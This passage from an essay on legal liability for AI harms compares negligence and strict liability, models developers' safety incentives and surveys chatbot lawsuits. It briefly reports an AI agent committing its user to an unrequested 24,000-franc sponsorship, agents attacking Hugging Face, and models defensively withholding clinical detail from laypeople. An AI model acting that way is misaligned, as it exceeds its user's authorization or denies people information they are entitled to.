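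Under negligence, even a court that looks closely can fault a developer only for omitting a precaution that somebody knew about, which is why Weil insists on strict liability. Shavell made a similar point in 1980, writing that a company will do too little safety research if the standard of care doesn't cover how much it does. Van der Merwe and colleagues reply that negligence can push a developer beyond what regulation requires when the rest of the industry is already doing more, though they agree that strict liability gives the clearer incentive. That pressure works on a company that lags behind its competitors, but it doesn't encourage the leading company to discover a better method.

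Strict liability also provides an incomplete incentive for safety research, because a discovery may help every developer while the company that paid for it saves only on its own accidents. Weil would fill this gap with prizes, subsidies and government research.

Negligence liability may even discourage some safety work. A company that investigates its model's dangers creates records that a plaintiff can use to prove it knew about them. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest remedies such as requiring companies to document risks, counting those documents in the company's favor, or applying strict liability to certain risks. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would solve only part of the problem at best, because evidence that a company knew about a danger would still expose it to punitive damages and probably to larger awards for pain and suffering.

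### Design defects

Products liability in American law falls between strict liability and negligence. Lawyers often call it strict because the victim doesn't have to prove that anyone at the company was careless. But she does have to prove that the product was defective, and how strict the rule is depends on the kind of defect.

If a factory produces one cracked bottle, the maker pays for any injury it causes, however good its quality control was. In *Liability for AI Harms*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview, Weil says this rule would rarely apply to AI, because it would take something like shipping a copy of the model with the wrong weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). A harmful AI system will usually have worked as designed, so the victim has to show a defect in the design. The usual test is whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury,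 taking into account its effects on price, performance and other features.

Weil considers this test close to negligence in practice. The court examines the product instead of the company's conduct, so the victim doesn't have to reconstruct how the company made its decisions. But if nobody knows how to build a safer model, the victim has no alternative design to cite and the developer pays nothing. The incentive for new research is therefore about as weak as under negligence. In the two-task example, a court could compare the model with a more thoroughly tested one, but protection against theft isn't part of the product's design, so the developer would again have little reason to improve that protection.

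Some states also use a stricter test, under which a product is defective if it was less safe than consumers would expect. Ramakrishnan says this may be the only genuinely strict test for a design defect, and that courts could very often reach the same results by inferring carelessness from the accident.

It isn't clear how much of this law applies to AI. Courts have mostly treated software as a service, unless it is part of a physical object. Even if courts class models as products, products liability wouldn't cover models that a company uses only internally, and Weil believes it wouldn't cover free models either.

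### Whether strict liability discourages useful products

So far the comparison has left out benefits that the developer can't charge for. Suppose the early release that earns $10 million and causes $15 million in expected harm also brings $8 million in benefits to people who pay nothing for it. The release is now worth making, because its total benefits of $18 million exceed the harm. Under strict liability the developer still waits, since it has to pay for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit. Under negligence it goes ahead, which is the right decision here, but it would also have gone ahead without the benefits to others, when the harm exceeded the gain.

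This is why van der Merwe and colleagues worry about innovation under strict liability, though they also see advantages in it and don't settle on the best mix of rules. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, a newsletter essay, goes much further, warning that tort liability could bring the dynamism of the software industry "to a dramatic halt." But that warning applies to tort liability in general, including negligence, which AI developers are already subject to.

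Weil's main answer is that the government should pay for outside benefits separately. A grant of $8 million would make the early release profitable again, and the developer would still have a reason to reduce the harm. He says Congress already spends billions on such subsidies, so excusing developers from liability for part of the harm would be an additional, badly targeted subsidy. He adds that excusing them makes sense only if liability would reduce the outside benefits by more than it reduced the harm. Many developers might instead make their systems safer without making them much less useful. He also expects regulation to hold back innovation at least as much as liability would for the same gain in safety, because officials would make some rules too strict and others too lax.

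Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy for AI doesn't affect how a model responds to a particular request. Suppose a thousand people ask a model to write code that checks a computer network for weaknesses. Each gets $100 of value beyond the subscription price, and one uses the code to break into a stranger's network and does $50,000 of damage. Answering them all is worth $100,000 to the users, twice the damage. But the developer receives the same subscription fees whether or not the model answers, so under strict liability it is better off if the model refuses. A large research grant doesn't change this, because the developer gets it either way. Only a subsidy for answering this kind of request would help, and Ramakrishnan thinks legislatures are unlikely to create anything so detailed. Under negligence, the developer pays only if answering was unreasonable.

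Ramakrishnan's argument is stronger than Weil's for everyday requests, because Weil's subsidies target forms of AI development rather than single answers. It is much weaker for abilities that few people need and that could do enormous damage, such as helping to design a pathogen, because the public loses little when a model refuses. Strict liability could apply only to such abilities, but Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw the line. An AI system that can attack a power grid by itself is clearly more dangerous than one that finds flaws in simple code, but many systems fall in between, and he thinks that sorting them would require the same judgments about reasonable risk that negligence already requires. He adds that once many models have a dangerous ability, releasing another one may help defenders more than attackers.

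The two sides are closer when a model misbehaves without anyone asking it to. Weil has worked on bills in Rhode Island and New York that would make developers strictly liable when an AI system does something that would be a tort if a person did it, and that no user or intermediary intended or could reasonably have anticipated. Ramakrishnan would keep negligence but let a jury infer carelessness from the malfunction alone, and he is open to making the developer prove that it was careful. He accepts that carefully drafted strict liability for clear malfunctions would largely avoid his objections about lost benefits. They still disagree about a developer that can prove it was careful. Weil's bills would make that developer pay anyway, which gives it a reason to look for precautions that no court would have demanded.

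### Paying twice for insurance

Strict liability may also be expensive for the people it protects. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, points out that many accident victims already have health or other insurance. When a company must also compensate them, its liability insurance covers the same injuries again, and the company recovers the cost through higher prices.

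Suppose a product causes an average of $50 a year in medical costs per buyer, which the buyers' health insurance already covers. Strict liability leads the seller to make the product safer, which lowers the average to $40, but the seller adds that $40 to the price. Buyers then pay $40 for cover they mostly have already, while their expected medical costs fall by $10. They are better off only if avoiding the injuries is worth at least another $30 to them. Geistfeld thinks supporters of strict liability have largely overlooked this cost, and that it could leave potential victims worse off than under negligence even if accidents become rarer.

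Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by looking at how health insurance works. Health and disability insurers don't charge people more for using risky AI products, so their customers have no financial reason to avoid those products or demand safer ones. Logue would therefore make manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries from AI systems, regardless of fault. Both could be right, since Geistfeld describes the cost of the second layer of insurance and Logue describes how the first layer affects people's choices. Which effect is larger depends on how much safer strict liability would make the products.

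Geistfeld's objection is strongest for injuries to insured customers, such as patients who rely on an AI diagnosis, because these customers pay both the insurance premiums and the higher price. It is weaker for injuries to people who never bought the product, and it hardly applies to losses that people don't normally insure against, such as money stolen in a scam.

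## Whether victims can sue and prove the cause

Under strict liability, a victim doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless, but she still has to prove that its system harmed her. The best result in the two-task example, a total of $144 million, assumes that every victim can prove this. The harm must be of a kind that courts compensate, and she must show that it would not have happened without the system, which lawyers call cause in fact. If a user, another company or a criminal did something in between, she also has to persuade the court that the developer is still responsible.

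### Harms that courts don't compensate

Tort law deals poorly with political disinformation because even if false news stories swing an election, no voter has an individual injury that a court could value in money. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, also describes a problem with races between developers. If a company publishes details of how it trained its model, slower rivals use them to catch up, and the leading companies respond by moving faster and taking less care. If one of them then has an accident, the company that published the details helped cause it. Weil thinks making that company pay would be neither feasible nor appropriate. That seems legally right, but it means that liability gives a developer no reason to consider how its decisions affect its rivals' caution.

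Liability is also a weak incentive for governments. Many cannot be sued without their consent, and Weil expects officials to respond more to political pressure than to damages anyway. If a government took over the leading AI companies, liability would lose most of its effect.

When many people each lose a little, a class action can combine their claims. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action in a federal court in California in October 2026 over OpenAI's collection of children's data. But a court has to agree that the claims are similar enough to hear together, and people have to know they lost something.

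National borders can also stop a case. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. The claim, which never went ahead, would have raised awkward questions about which country's courts and laws applied. Weil points out that even a plaintiff who wins at home may collect nothing if the developer has no substantial assets in that country. He suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments.

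### Whether the system made a difference

Courts usually require a victim to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose that 20 of every million people with an illness would normally die of it in a given month. A chatbot persuades a million patients to stop taking their medicine, and 30 die that month. The chatbot caused 10 of the deaths, but nobody can tell which 10. Each family can show only a one-in-three chance that the chatbot caused the death, so all 30 lose and the developer pays nothing. If 60 had died, the chance would be two in three, so all 60 families would win and the developer would pay for 20 deaths it didn't cause.

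A family can make a stronger case with evidence about its own relative, which the developer often holds. Courts can order the developer to produce it. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge gave OpenAI until April 17 to hand over the chat logs of a man whose former girlfriend feared he would use ChatGPT to plan violence, as Bloomberg Government reported in *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

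A log records what a system wrote, but not necessarily why or what effect it had. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, a law-firm report, says that after a patient is hurt, the parties may dispute whether the error came from the tool, the doctor's use of it or both, and whether the error caused the injury. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) argues that courts should settle such questions by reading the log to find where the system departed from what the user had authorized. Yao opposes looking inside the neural network for answers because methods for interpreting networks aren't reliable enough to serve as evidence.

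Often there is no log of the model's use, for example when a scammer downloads an open-weight model (one whose weights the developer has published) and runs it on his own computer. His victims may never learn that a model wrote the emails, let alone which one. If they do, the developer can argue that the scammer caused the harm by retraining the model to remove its safeguards. People who steal a model have even more reason to hide which one they are using.

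Long supply chains can make it unclear who is liable, even when everyone cooperates. Tran gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American developer's open model, and the chatbot gives patients false information. The local company is fairly clearly responsible, but whether the American developer shares that responsibility is "legally unsettled," in Tran's words.

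### People who act in between

Even a defendant who caused a harm doesn't always have to pay for it. The harm must also be closely enough connected to what the defendant did, a test called proximate cause, and courts usually decide this by asking whether the harm was foreseeable. Yao describes a man who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship he had not asked for. The agent's developer could hardly have predicted that particular deal.

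Some scholars answer that the developer could predict the general kind of mistake, which should be enough. Yao accepts that this may establish a duty of care, but says this doesn't settle how to divide the blame between the developer and the user. For systems that change their own goals without checking with anyone, Yao would borrow from the law on employees who stray from their assigned work, and from strict products liability.

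A California law, AB 316, prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability merely because the system acted autonomously. The company can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else caused it.

A crime by someone else doesn't automatically end the developer's responsibility. American courts can hold a company liable for another person's crime if the danger of that crime was the reason the company had to take care. This could help victims of the worst misuse, because a developer whose published safety framework discusses engineered pathogens would struggle to argue that an attack with one was unforeseeable. Suicide cases are often harder for plaintiffs because courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, with some exceptions.

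### What courts have decided about chatbots

Most of the prominent injury suits against AI developers involve chatbots and either self-harm or violence. By the end of November 2026, none of the cases below had produced a finding that a chatbot caused the harm. The claims in the complaints are allegations, and the rulings mostly concern whether and where a suit may proceed.

The mother of a teenager who died by suicide sued the company behind Character.AI, a chatbot companion service. The defendants argued that a chatbot's output is protected speech. As Futurism reported, Judge Anne Conway was not persuaded at that early stage, although she dismissed some of the claims. Character.AI later settled (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*), which left undecided whether the chatbot caused the death.

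The Raine family's suit against OpenAI is now part of a larger proceeding. In February 2026, a judge ordered the coordination of suits from several California counties, which will go through pretrial stages together in San Francisco (California Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). In its answer to the Raines, OpenAI denied responsibility and said that if anything caused Adam's death, it was at least partly his own "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* (2026).

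Cause in fact may be the main difficulty in a suit that the parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, filed in October 2026. They allege that ChatGPT devised a plan for her to stop her seizure medicine over about 25 days, and that she died at the end of it. According to the complaint, the medical examiner attributed her death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy and found little of the medicine in her body. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* (2026) notes that neither finding establishes that OpenAI is legally responsible. Evidence about the individual patient, such as the low level of medicine, can strengthen a case, but people with epilepsy sometimes die this way without stopping their medicine. Her parents will also have to show that she would not have stopped without ChatGPT.

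In a case from Lebanon, the parents of 15-year-old Mathias Habib say police investigators named his long philosophical discussions with an AI system as a contributing factor in his suicide (LBCI, *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib*, 2026). Even if their account is accurate, the suicide might have happened without those discussions, and the California court will have to weigh the evidence itself.

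Other cases depend on what someone else did. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in Connecticut in 2025, and the deaths led to separate suits, one in state court over whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing and one in federal court over his suicide. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to halt the federal suit in favor of the state one, deciding only that the state case might not resolve everything (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

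The widow of a man killed in the 2025 Florida State University shooting alleges that ChatGPT either failed to connect the signs of danger in the accused gunman's conversations or was never designed to recognize them. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he was planning and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The company also asked the court to dismiss the amended suits, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on November 25 in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*.

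James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his estranged wife plan to poison him, including doses calculated for his weight, according to CBS News' *Man sues OpenAI, alleges ChatGPT aided wife in murder plot against him* (2026). Prosecutors dropped the criminal case against her in April 2026 because they considered the evidence insufficient. A civil court requires less proof than a criminal one, but Gates will presumably still have to prove the poisoning before he can prove that a chatbot contributed to it.

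After a mass shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, witnesses brought 30 new suits against OpenAI. The province's premier blamed the company for walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). Witnesses without physical injuries may face limits on claims for purely emotional harm. The province is fighting to keep a related case in a California federal court, arguing that the most important evidence, the shooter's chat logs and the company's internal review records, is in the United States (Capriel, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*, 2026).

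The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately on October 14, 2026, in complaints that share long passages and the same lawyers. Bernard and Hendrix describe the main charge as making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The complaints also cover children's data and AI agents that commit computer crimes. For the computer crimes, they cite OpenAI's admissions about its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Iowa's complaint has a separate count about testing autonomous agents. Florida had brought a similar suit in June, so nine state courts may consider many of the same claims.

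States that accuse a company of making false safety claims usually sue under consumer-protection law, which generally allows penalties for deceptive statements without proof that they injured a particular person. This avoids much of the difficulty of proving causation. But a company can comply by promising less, which is cheaper than making its product safer.

### When victims can recover for only some harms

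The recovery rate for a kind of harm is the share of that harm for which victims are actually paid damages. In the two-task example, testing mostly protects the model's users, who know which model they used and can point to a log. Security protects people whom thieves might attack with a stolen model, and these people will rarely know where the model came from. Suppose that victims recover damages for all the harm testing could have prevented, but only 20 percent of the harm security could have prevented.

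The developer already bears half of any harm without new liability, and strict liability adds the other half whenever victims recover. A unit of testing is therefore worth 4 + 4 = 8 to the developer, and a unit of security is worth 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 6. It adds effort until

*m* + 0.5*u* = 8

*u* + 0.5*m* = 6

The solution is about *m* = 6.7 and *u* = 2.7, and the total is $154.7 million. That is slightly better than no liability, but security has fallen to 2.7 units, below the 4 that the developer would have done without liability. This is multitask distortion again, even though nobody has set a test, because the developer shifts its effort toward the harms that people can sue over.

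If victims recover for half of each kind of harm, the developer does too little of both tasks but divides its effort between them in the right proportion, with *m* = 3, *u* = 6 and a total of $147.5 million. A court can correct this by doubling damages, Shavell's remedy for wrongdoers who sometimes escape liability.

The same remedy backfires when recovery is uneven. If the court multiplies all damages by *k*, the developer chooses

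*m* = 2 + 4.67*k*

*u* = 4 − 1.33*k*

until security reaches zero at *k* = 3. Each increase in *k* adds $4 million to the value of a unit of testing and only $1 million to the value of a unit of security, and the extra testing takes up the engineers' time. A court that multiplied by five, to offset the one-in-five recovery rate for security, would get 24 units of testing and no security.

| Harm that victims recover | Damages multiplied by | Testing (*m*) | Security (*u*) | Total |
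|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no liability) | – | 2 | 4 | 158 |
| All | 1 | 4 | 8 | 144 |
| Half of each kind | 1 | 3 | 6 | 147.5 |
| Half of each kind | 2 | 4 | 8 | 144 |
| All for testing, 20% for security | 1 | 6.7 | 2.7 | 154.7 |
| All for testing, 20% for security | 5 | 24 | 0 | 296 |
| All for testing, none for security | 1 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 160.7 |

The best single multiplier for the uneven case is about 0.7, which pays victims less than they lost and lowers the total only to $153.8 million. With any multiplier above about 1.4, the total is higher than with no liability. A multiplier of 1 for harm tied to testing and 5 for harm tied to security would work, but the court would have to know how often each kind of victim recovers. If victims never recover for some kind of harm, as with a swung election, there is no case in which to award a multiplier.

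Much of this depends on assuming that the two tasks compete for the same engineers. If they didn't, liability with the same uneven recovery would raise security from 5 units to 6, which would still be too little.

In a model of AI products that can cause both ordinary and extreme losses, Chen finds that raising damages for ordinary losses above the actual harm can be worthwhile. In this model, a well-designed liability rule can be efficient when research reduces an AI system's risks in general. But when research can target extreme risk specifically, liability cannot be fully efficient, and regulating that risk can do better.

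*AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) models a company that builds a medical AI system for two groups of patients, one of which costs more to serve accurately. Doctors face liability when the system's errors fall more heavily on that group. As liability increases, doctors at first use the system less for these patients. As it increases further, they use it more, because the company shifts investment toward narrowing the accuracy gap or makes the system equally accurate for both groups. So liability can change what a company works on even when someone else pays the damages. In this model, a rule requiring equal accuracy can leave both groups worse off.

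The Wan complaint contains a possible real example. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026), the family's lawyers point out that users cannot override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text in OpenAI's public rulebook for its models, while the guidance against regulated medical advice has less authority. Copyright owners may well be better placed to sue than patients, but the difference between the rules doesn't show that OpenAI wrote them with that in mind.

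### Paying less without doing less harm

A real company can reduce what it pays for harm by making itself harder to sue, as well as by making its system safer. The analysis so far has considered only safety improvements.

Developers can also reduce their liability through contracts and warnings. The HLC report says that developers of medical tools could lower their litigation risk by stating in marketing and training materials that the tools don't replace a doctor's judgment, and that contract terms may also be a useful defense. Such a statement prevents harm if it makes doctors check the tool's answers, but if nobody reads it, it only passes the cost to the doctor or the hospital. OpenAI seems to make a similar argument against a dead user's family in the Raine case, where it refers to "unauthorized use". Contracts are less useful against claims by strangers, who never agreed to them.

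Settlements cost money, so they give a developer some reason to be careful. But a confidential settlement can keep internal documents from the next victim, who then has to gather evidence from scratch. A company that expects a hundred similar suits can afford to pay the first plaintiff extra for silence, and the other ninety-nine may recover less as a result.

A developer also decides much of what evidence a court will later have. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) studies AI systems that act as doctors and centers its analysis on the legally usable record, which includes the inputs, logs, warnings, prescriptions and outcomes. If the record separates the system's errors from a patient's failure to follow instructions and from the natural course of the disease, making the developer pay for the system's errors gives the right incentives. If the record is too coarse for that, the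 ideal result may be unattainable. For example, the record might show what the system prescribed and that the patient got worse, but not whether she took the pills. Making the developer pay then gives it a reason to prescribe well, but also insures the patient against the consequences of skipping her pills.

When several causes combine, Chan argues that courts should base damages on a score for marginal responsibility rather than on their best guess about which cause was responsible. The score presumably has to reflect how much a change in the system's behavior would have changed the outcome. Depending on the record, the best rule in Chan's model may be strict liability, negligence, a safe harbor, shared fault or no liability.

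Chan calls the developer's influence over the record "algorithmic defensive design." In a hypothetical example, a medical chatbot causes $20 million of expected harm, and the developer pays for all of it. A better design would cost $4 million and prevent $5 million of harm, so the developer would adopt it. But for $1 million, the developer could instead add warnings that few patients read and log each time a patient ignores one. If this prevented no harm but let the developer win 40 percent of the cases, it would save the developer $8 million in damages. The better design would then save only $3 million in damages, less than it costs, so the developer would drop it.

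Developers can make models cautious to protect themselves from lawsuits. *Defensive AI* (2026) reports that most leading models hedge when a layperson describes symptoms, but give the full clinical picture when a physician describes the same ones. Fear of lawsuits may not be the only reason, since physicians can also use blunt information more safely. The paper argues that measures meant to avoid suits over bad advice may lead models to withhold warnings about life-threatening conditions, which could itself create liability. But a patient who got a vague answer may never learn what the model could have told her, and she is less likely to sue than a patient who followed bad advice.

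### Making the cause easier to prove

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier for victims to prove their case. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly includes software. As in American products liability, victims have to prove a defect but not carelessness. They also have to prove damage and that the defect caused it. Courts must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence after a court order, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once a victim has shown a defect, courts must presume that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes.

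The broadest presumption applies to technically complex cases. If the victim would find proof excessively difficult but shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court presumes it, and the company has to prove otherwise. Tran sees such presumptions as part of a shift toward stricter liability, although a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, was never adopted.

The directive could make a large difference for someone injured by a chatbot she used herself, but it does much less for the harms that are hardest to sue over. It compensates individuals for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm) and damage to personal property or data, so it doesn't cover a company's losses or a changed election result. A victim still has to know whose product hurt her. Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt, and anyone who substantially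 modifies a product outside the original maker's control is treated as the maker of the modified version. The company has to disclose only evidence it has, so it isn't penalized under this duty for never having kept a log. A duty to keep logs would have to come from a rule set in advance.

Such a reform can therefore make recovery more uneven. Suppose victims recover for 60 percent of the harm tied to testing and 20 percent of the harm tied to security. The developer would do about 4.5 units of testing and 3.7 of security, for a total of $152.1 million. If new presumptions raised the rate for testing to 100 percent and left security at 20 percent, security would fall to 2.7 units and the total would rise to $154.7 million. More victims would be compensated, which is itself a good reason for the reform, but the developer would divide its safety work less well.

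When harm might have happened anyway, proportional liability makes the developer pay each victim the value of the loss multiplied by the probability that its system caused it. In the example with 30 deaths, it would pay each family a third of the damages, which adds up to full damages for the 10 deaths it caused. With 60 deaths, it would pay each family two-thirds, which adds up to full damages for the 40 it caused. But families of people who would have died anyway receive some money, and the other families receive too little. The result also depends on a good estimate of how much the chatbot raised the risk, which would be very hard to produce for suicides. American courts rarely divide damages in this way, although many allow something similar when a doctor's mistake costs a patient a chance of recovery.

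Market-share liability applies when nobody can tell whose product caused the harm. California's Supreme Court accepted it in 1980 in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*. The case was about DES, a drug that pregnant women had taken and that caused cancer in some of their daughters years later. The daughters could not find out which company had made their mothers' pills, so the court let them collect from each manufacturer in proportion to its market share, unless the manufacturer could prove that it hadn't made the pills.

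The pills were essentially identical, so market share was a reasonable guide to the harm each company had done. AI models differ a great deal, and so does the care companies take to protect them. Suppose the developer in the two-task example has 40 percent of the market and pays that share of all untraceable harm. When it improves its security, its liability falls by only 40 percent of the harm the improvement prevents, and its rivals save the rest. A unit of security is worth 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 7 to the developer. It therefore does 6 units of testing and 4 of security, the same amount of security as without liability, for a total of $150 million. That is better than the $154.7 million total when victims recover only 20 percent of such harm. But the developer also pays 40 percent of the harm its careless rivals cause, whatever it does itself. A court could adjust each company's share to reflect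 how well it protects its models, but then it would have to measure their security.

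## Whether the developer can pay

A victim who wins her case still has to collect the money. If the developer is judgment-proof, she loses whatever it cannot pay.

### Why insolvency weakens care

Shavell (1986) shows in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a judgment-proof injurer, one who cannot pay for all the harm he might cause, takes too little care. He may also take up an activity that he would avoid if he had to pay in full. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets, which might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses because the utility can lose only the $100 million.

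Suppose an AI developer has $2 billion in assets and there is a 2 percent chance that its system will do $20 billion of harm. Suppose also that victims always sue and win, so the developer's inability to pay is the only problem. The expected harm is $400 million, but the developer expects to pay only 2 percent of $2 billion, or $40 million.

For $100 million, the developer could cut the chance from 2 percent to 1 percent, perhaps by testing the system for longer before release. This would save society $200 million in expected harm. It would save the developer 1 percent of $2 billion, or $20 million, so the developer doesn't do it.

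The developer could instead spend $50 million to limit the damage, perhaps with monitoring that stops an attack within hours. The chance would stay at 2 percent, but the harm would fall from $20 billion to $5 billion. This would reduce the expected harm by $300 million but save the developer nothing, because a judgment of either size would take everything it has.

| Option ($ millions) | Cost | Expected harm | Total for society | Developer's expected damages | Total for developer |
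|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 400 | 400 | 40 | 40 |
| Halve the chance | 100 | 200 | 300 | 20 | 120 |
| Limit the harm | 50 | 100 | 150 | 40 | 90 |
| Do both | 150 | 50 | 200 | 20 | 170 |

Limiting the harm is the best choice for society, but the developer gains nothing from it. Once the harm is limited to $5 billion, halving its probability would save society only $50 million on average, which is less than the halving would cost.

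So insolvency affects which safety work a developer does as well as how much. If halving the chance cost only $15 million, this developer would do it, but it wouldn't spend even $1 million to cut the harm from $20 billion to $5 billion. Limiting the harm pays only if it brings the harm below what the developer owns. If monitoring could cut the harm to $1 billion, the developer would keep its other $1 billion after an accident, which is worth $20 million to it in advance. (Shavell's 1986 model assumes a harm of fixed size, so it covers only precautions that change the chance.)

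The same thing can happen in the two-task example. Suppose testing prevents ordinary accidents, which the developer can pay for, while security prevents catastrophes ten times larger than the developer could pay for. A unit of security still prevents $10 million of expected harm but saves the developer at most $1 million. Under strict liability, the developer does 8 units of testing and no security, for a total of $168 million, compared with the lowest possible total of $144 million. Without liability, it would do 4 units of testing and no security, for a total of $176 million. Liability still helps, but only by reducing the accidents the developer could pay for.

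*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) discusses an effect that works the other way. Money that a company spends on safety is no longer there for victims to collect, so a company that may go bankrupt bears slightly less than the full cost of its precautions. This effect is too small to matter when accidents are rare. If the developer in the table spent $100 million on halving the chance of an accident, it would have $100 million less to lose in one, but at a 1 percent chance of an accident, that lowers its expected loss by only $1 million.

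### Negligence and voluntary insurance

Shavell found that insolvency weakens safety incentives less under negligence than under strict liability. Under strict liability, a precaution only makes it less likely that the developer will have to pay, but under negligence it can free the developer from paying at all.

Suppose the developer has $3 billion and a court would treat the $50 million monitoring system as reasonable care. If the developer skips the monitoring, it expects to lose 2 percent of $3 billion, or $60 million, so it buys the system. Under strict liability, buying the system would not reduce the developer's expected loss from liability, and the developer would need more than $7.5 billion in assets for the system to be worth its price. With only $2 billion, the developer would skip the monitoring under either rule.

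This counts against Weil's preference for strict liability, at least for developers in the middle range of wealth. But the argument depends on the court knowing that monitoring was the right precaution, and a court is least likely to know that when the danger is new.

Insurance could pay what the developer can't, but a developer has little reason to buy enough of it. At a fair price, $20 billion of cover in the example would cost $400 million, and $360 million of that would pay for harm the developer would not otherwise have to pay for. Trout reports that existing policies have low limits on each claim and almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure. He concludes that the economy is largely uninsured against catastrophes caused by advanced AI. That will probably remain true unless a law requires developers to buy cover.

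### Evidence from polluters

Oil and gas drillers are a good test of the theory because many are small and a badly run well can cost a lot to clean up. A 2001 Texas law required drillers to buy private insurance for damage beyond their own assets. According to the American Economic Association's summary, insurers based premiums on a driller's safety record and its ability to cover its environmental costs.

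Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used Texas administrative data to compare how large and small drillers responded to an insurance requirement. Small drillers produced less, and their environmental outcomes improved substantially. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Some high-cost production also stopped, and Boomhower thinks it may have been costing society more than it was worth.

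These results fit Shavell's model, in which companies that can't pay for harm take too little care and do too much of the risky activity. But the law both made drillers pay in advance for harm they could have avoided paying for through bankruptcy and gave insurers a reason to watch them. Either change could have improved safety.

Akey and Appel, in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied a change in the opposite direction. A company's shareholders normally lose only what they invested, even when the shareholder is a parent company that owns all of a subsidiary. Some federal appeals courts had been more willing than others to hold parents liable for cleaning up their subsidiaries' toxic waste. The Supreme Court overruled those courts in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), which gave parents in their regions a protection that parents elsewhere already had.

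Akey and Appel found that subsidiaries whose parents had gained protection increased their toxic emissions by 5 to 9 percent relative to the others. These subsidiaries invested less in equipment that reduces pollution, and Akey and Appel found no evidence that they produced more or moved production between plants. The less solvent subsidiaries accounted for most of the increase, as the theory predicts, because they were the most likely to leave cleanup bills they couldn't pay. Sussman (2019) called the work careful in *Discussion*, his conference comments on the paper, and put the fall in production-related pollution control at 15 to 17 percent.

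Emissions rose modestly when parents had to cover less of the harm, but *Bestfoods* removed only one source of liability, and the subsidiaries could still lose their own assets. The Texas result makes this one more convincing, because pollution fell there when drillers had to cover more of the harm.

The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports a larger figure from a study of chemical companies, in which an extra layer of corporate hierarchy was associated with 39 percent more toxic emissions. This is weaker evidence, because companies with dirtier businesses may add layers for other reasons.

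An AI company could also put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with little money. The pollution studies suggest that the company would then take less care, though they can't show how much less. Pollution happens often enough for insurers and researchers to measure it, whereas an AI developer could be careless for years before a catastrophe revealed it.

### What happened at Character.AI

Character.AI, whose app lets people create and talk to chatbot characters, settled the suit over a Florida teenager's suicide but went bankrupt before it had paid. Two former Google engineers founded the company in 2021, and investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023. In 2024 Google hired the founders back as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal, according to PYMNTS's *Character AI Files for Bankruptcy and Signs $20 Million Disney Deal* (2026).

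That same year, the teenager's mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, Google and Google's parent, Alphabet. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had felt he was in love with a chatbot, and she alleged that the company failed to offer help or notify her when he expressed suicidal thoughts. Families in other states, including Colorado, Texas and New York, also sued (Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets*).

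Kentucky followed with a lawsuit in January 2026, alleging that the chatbots had led children into self-harm. Pennsylvania sued in May after a chatbot allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a fake license number, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The US government and authorities in Britain, Italy, Russia and Australia opened investigations.

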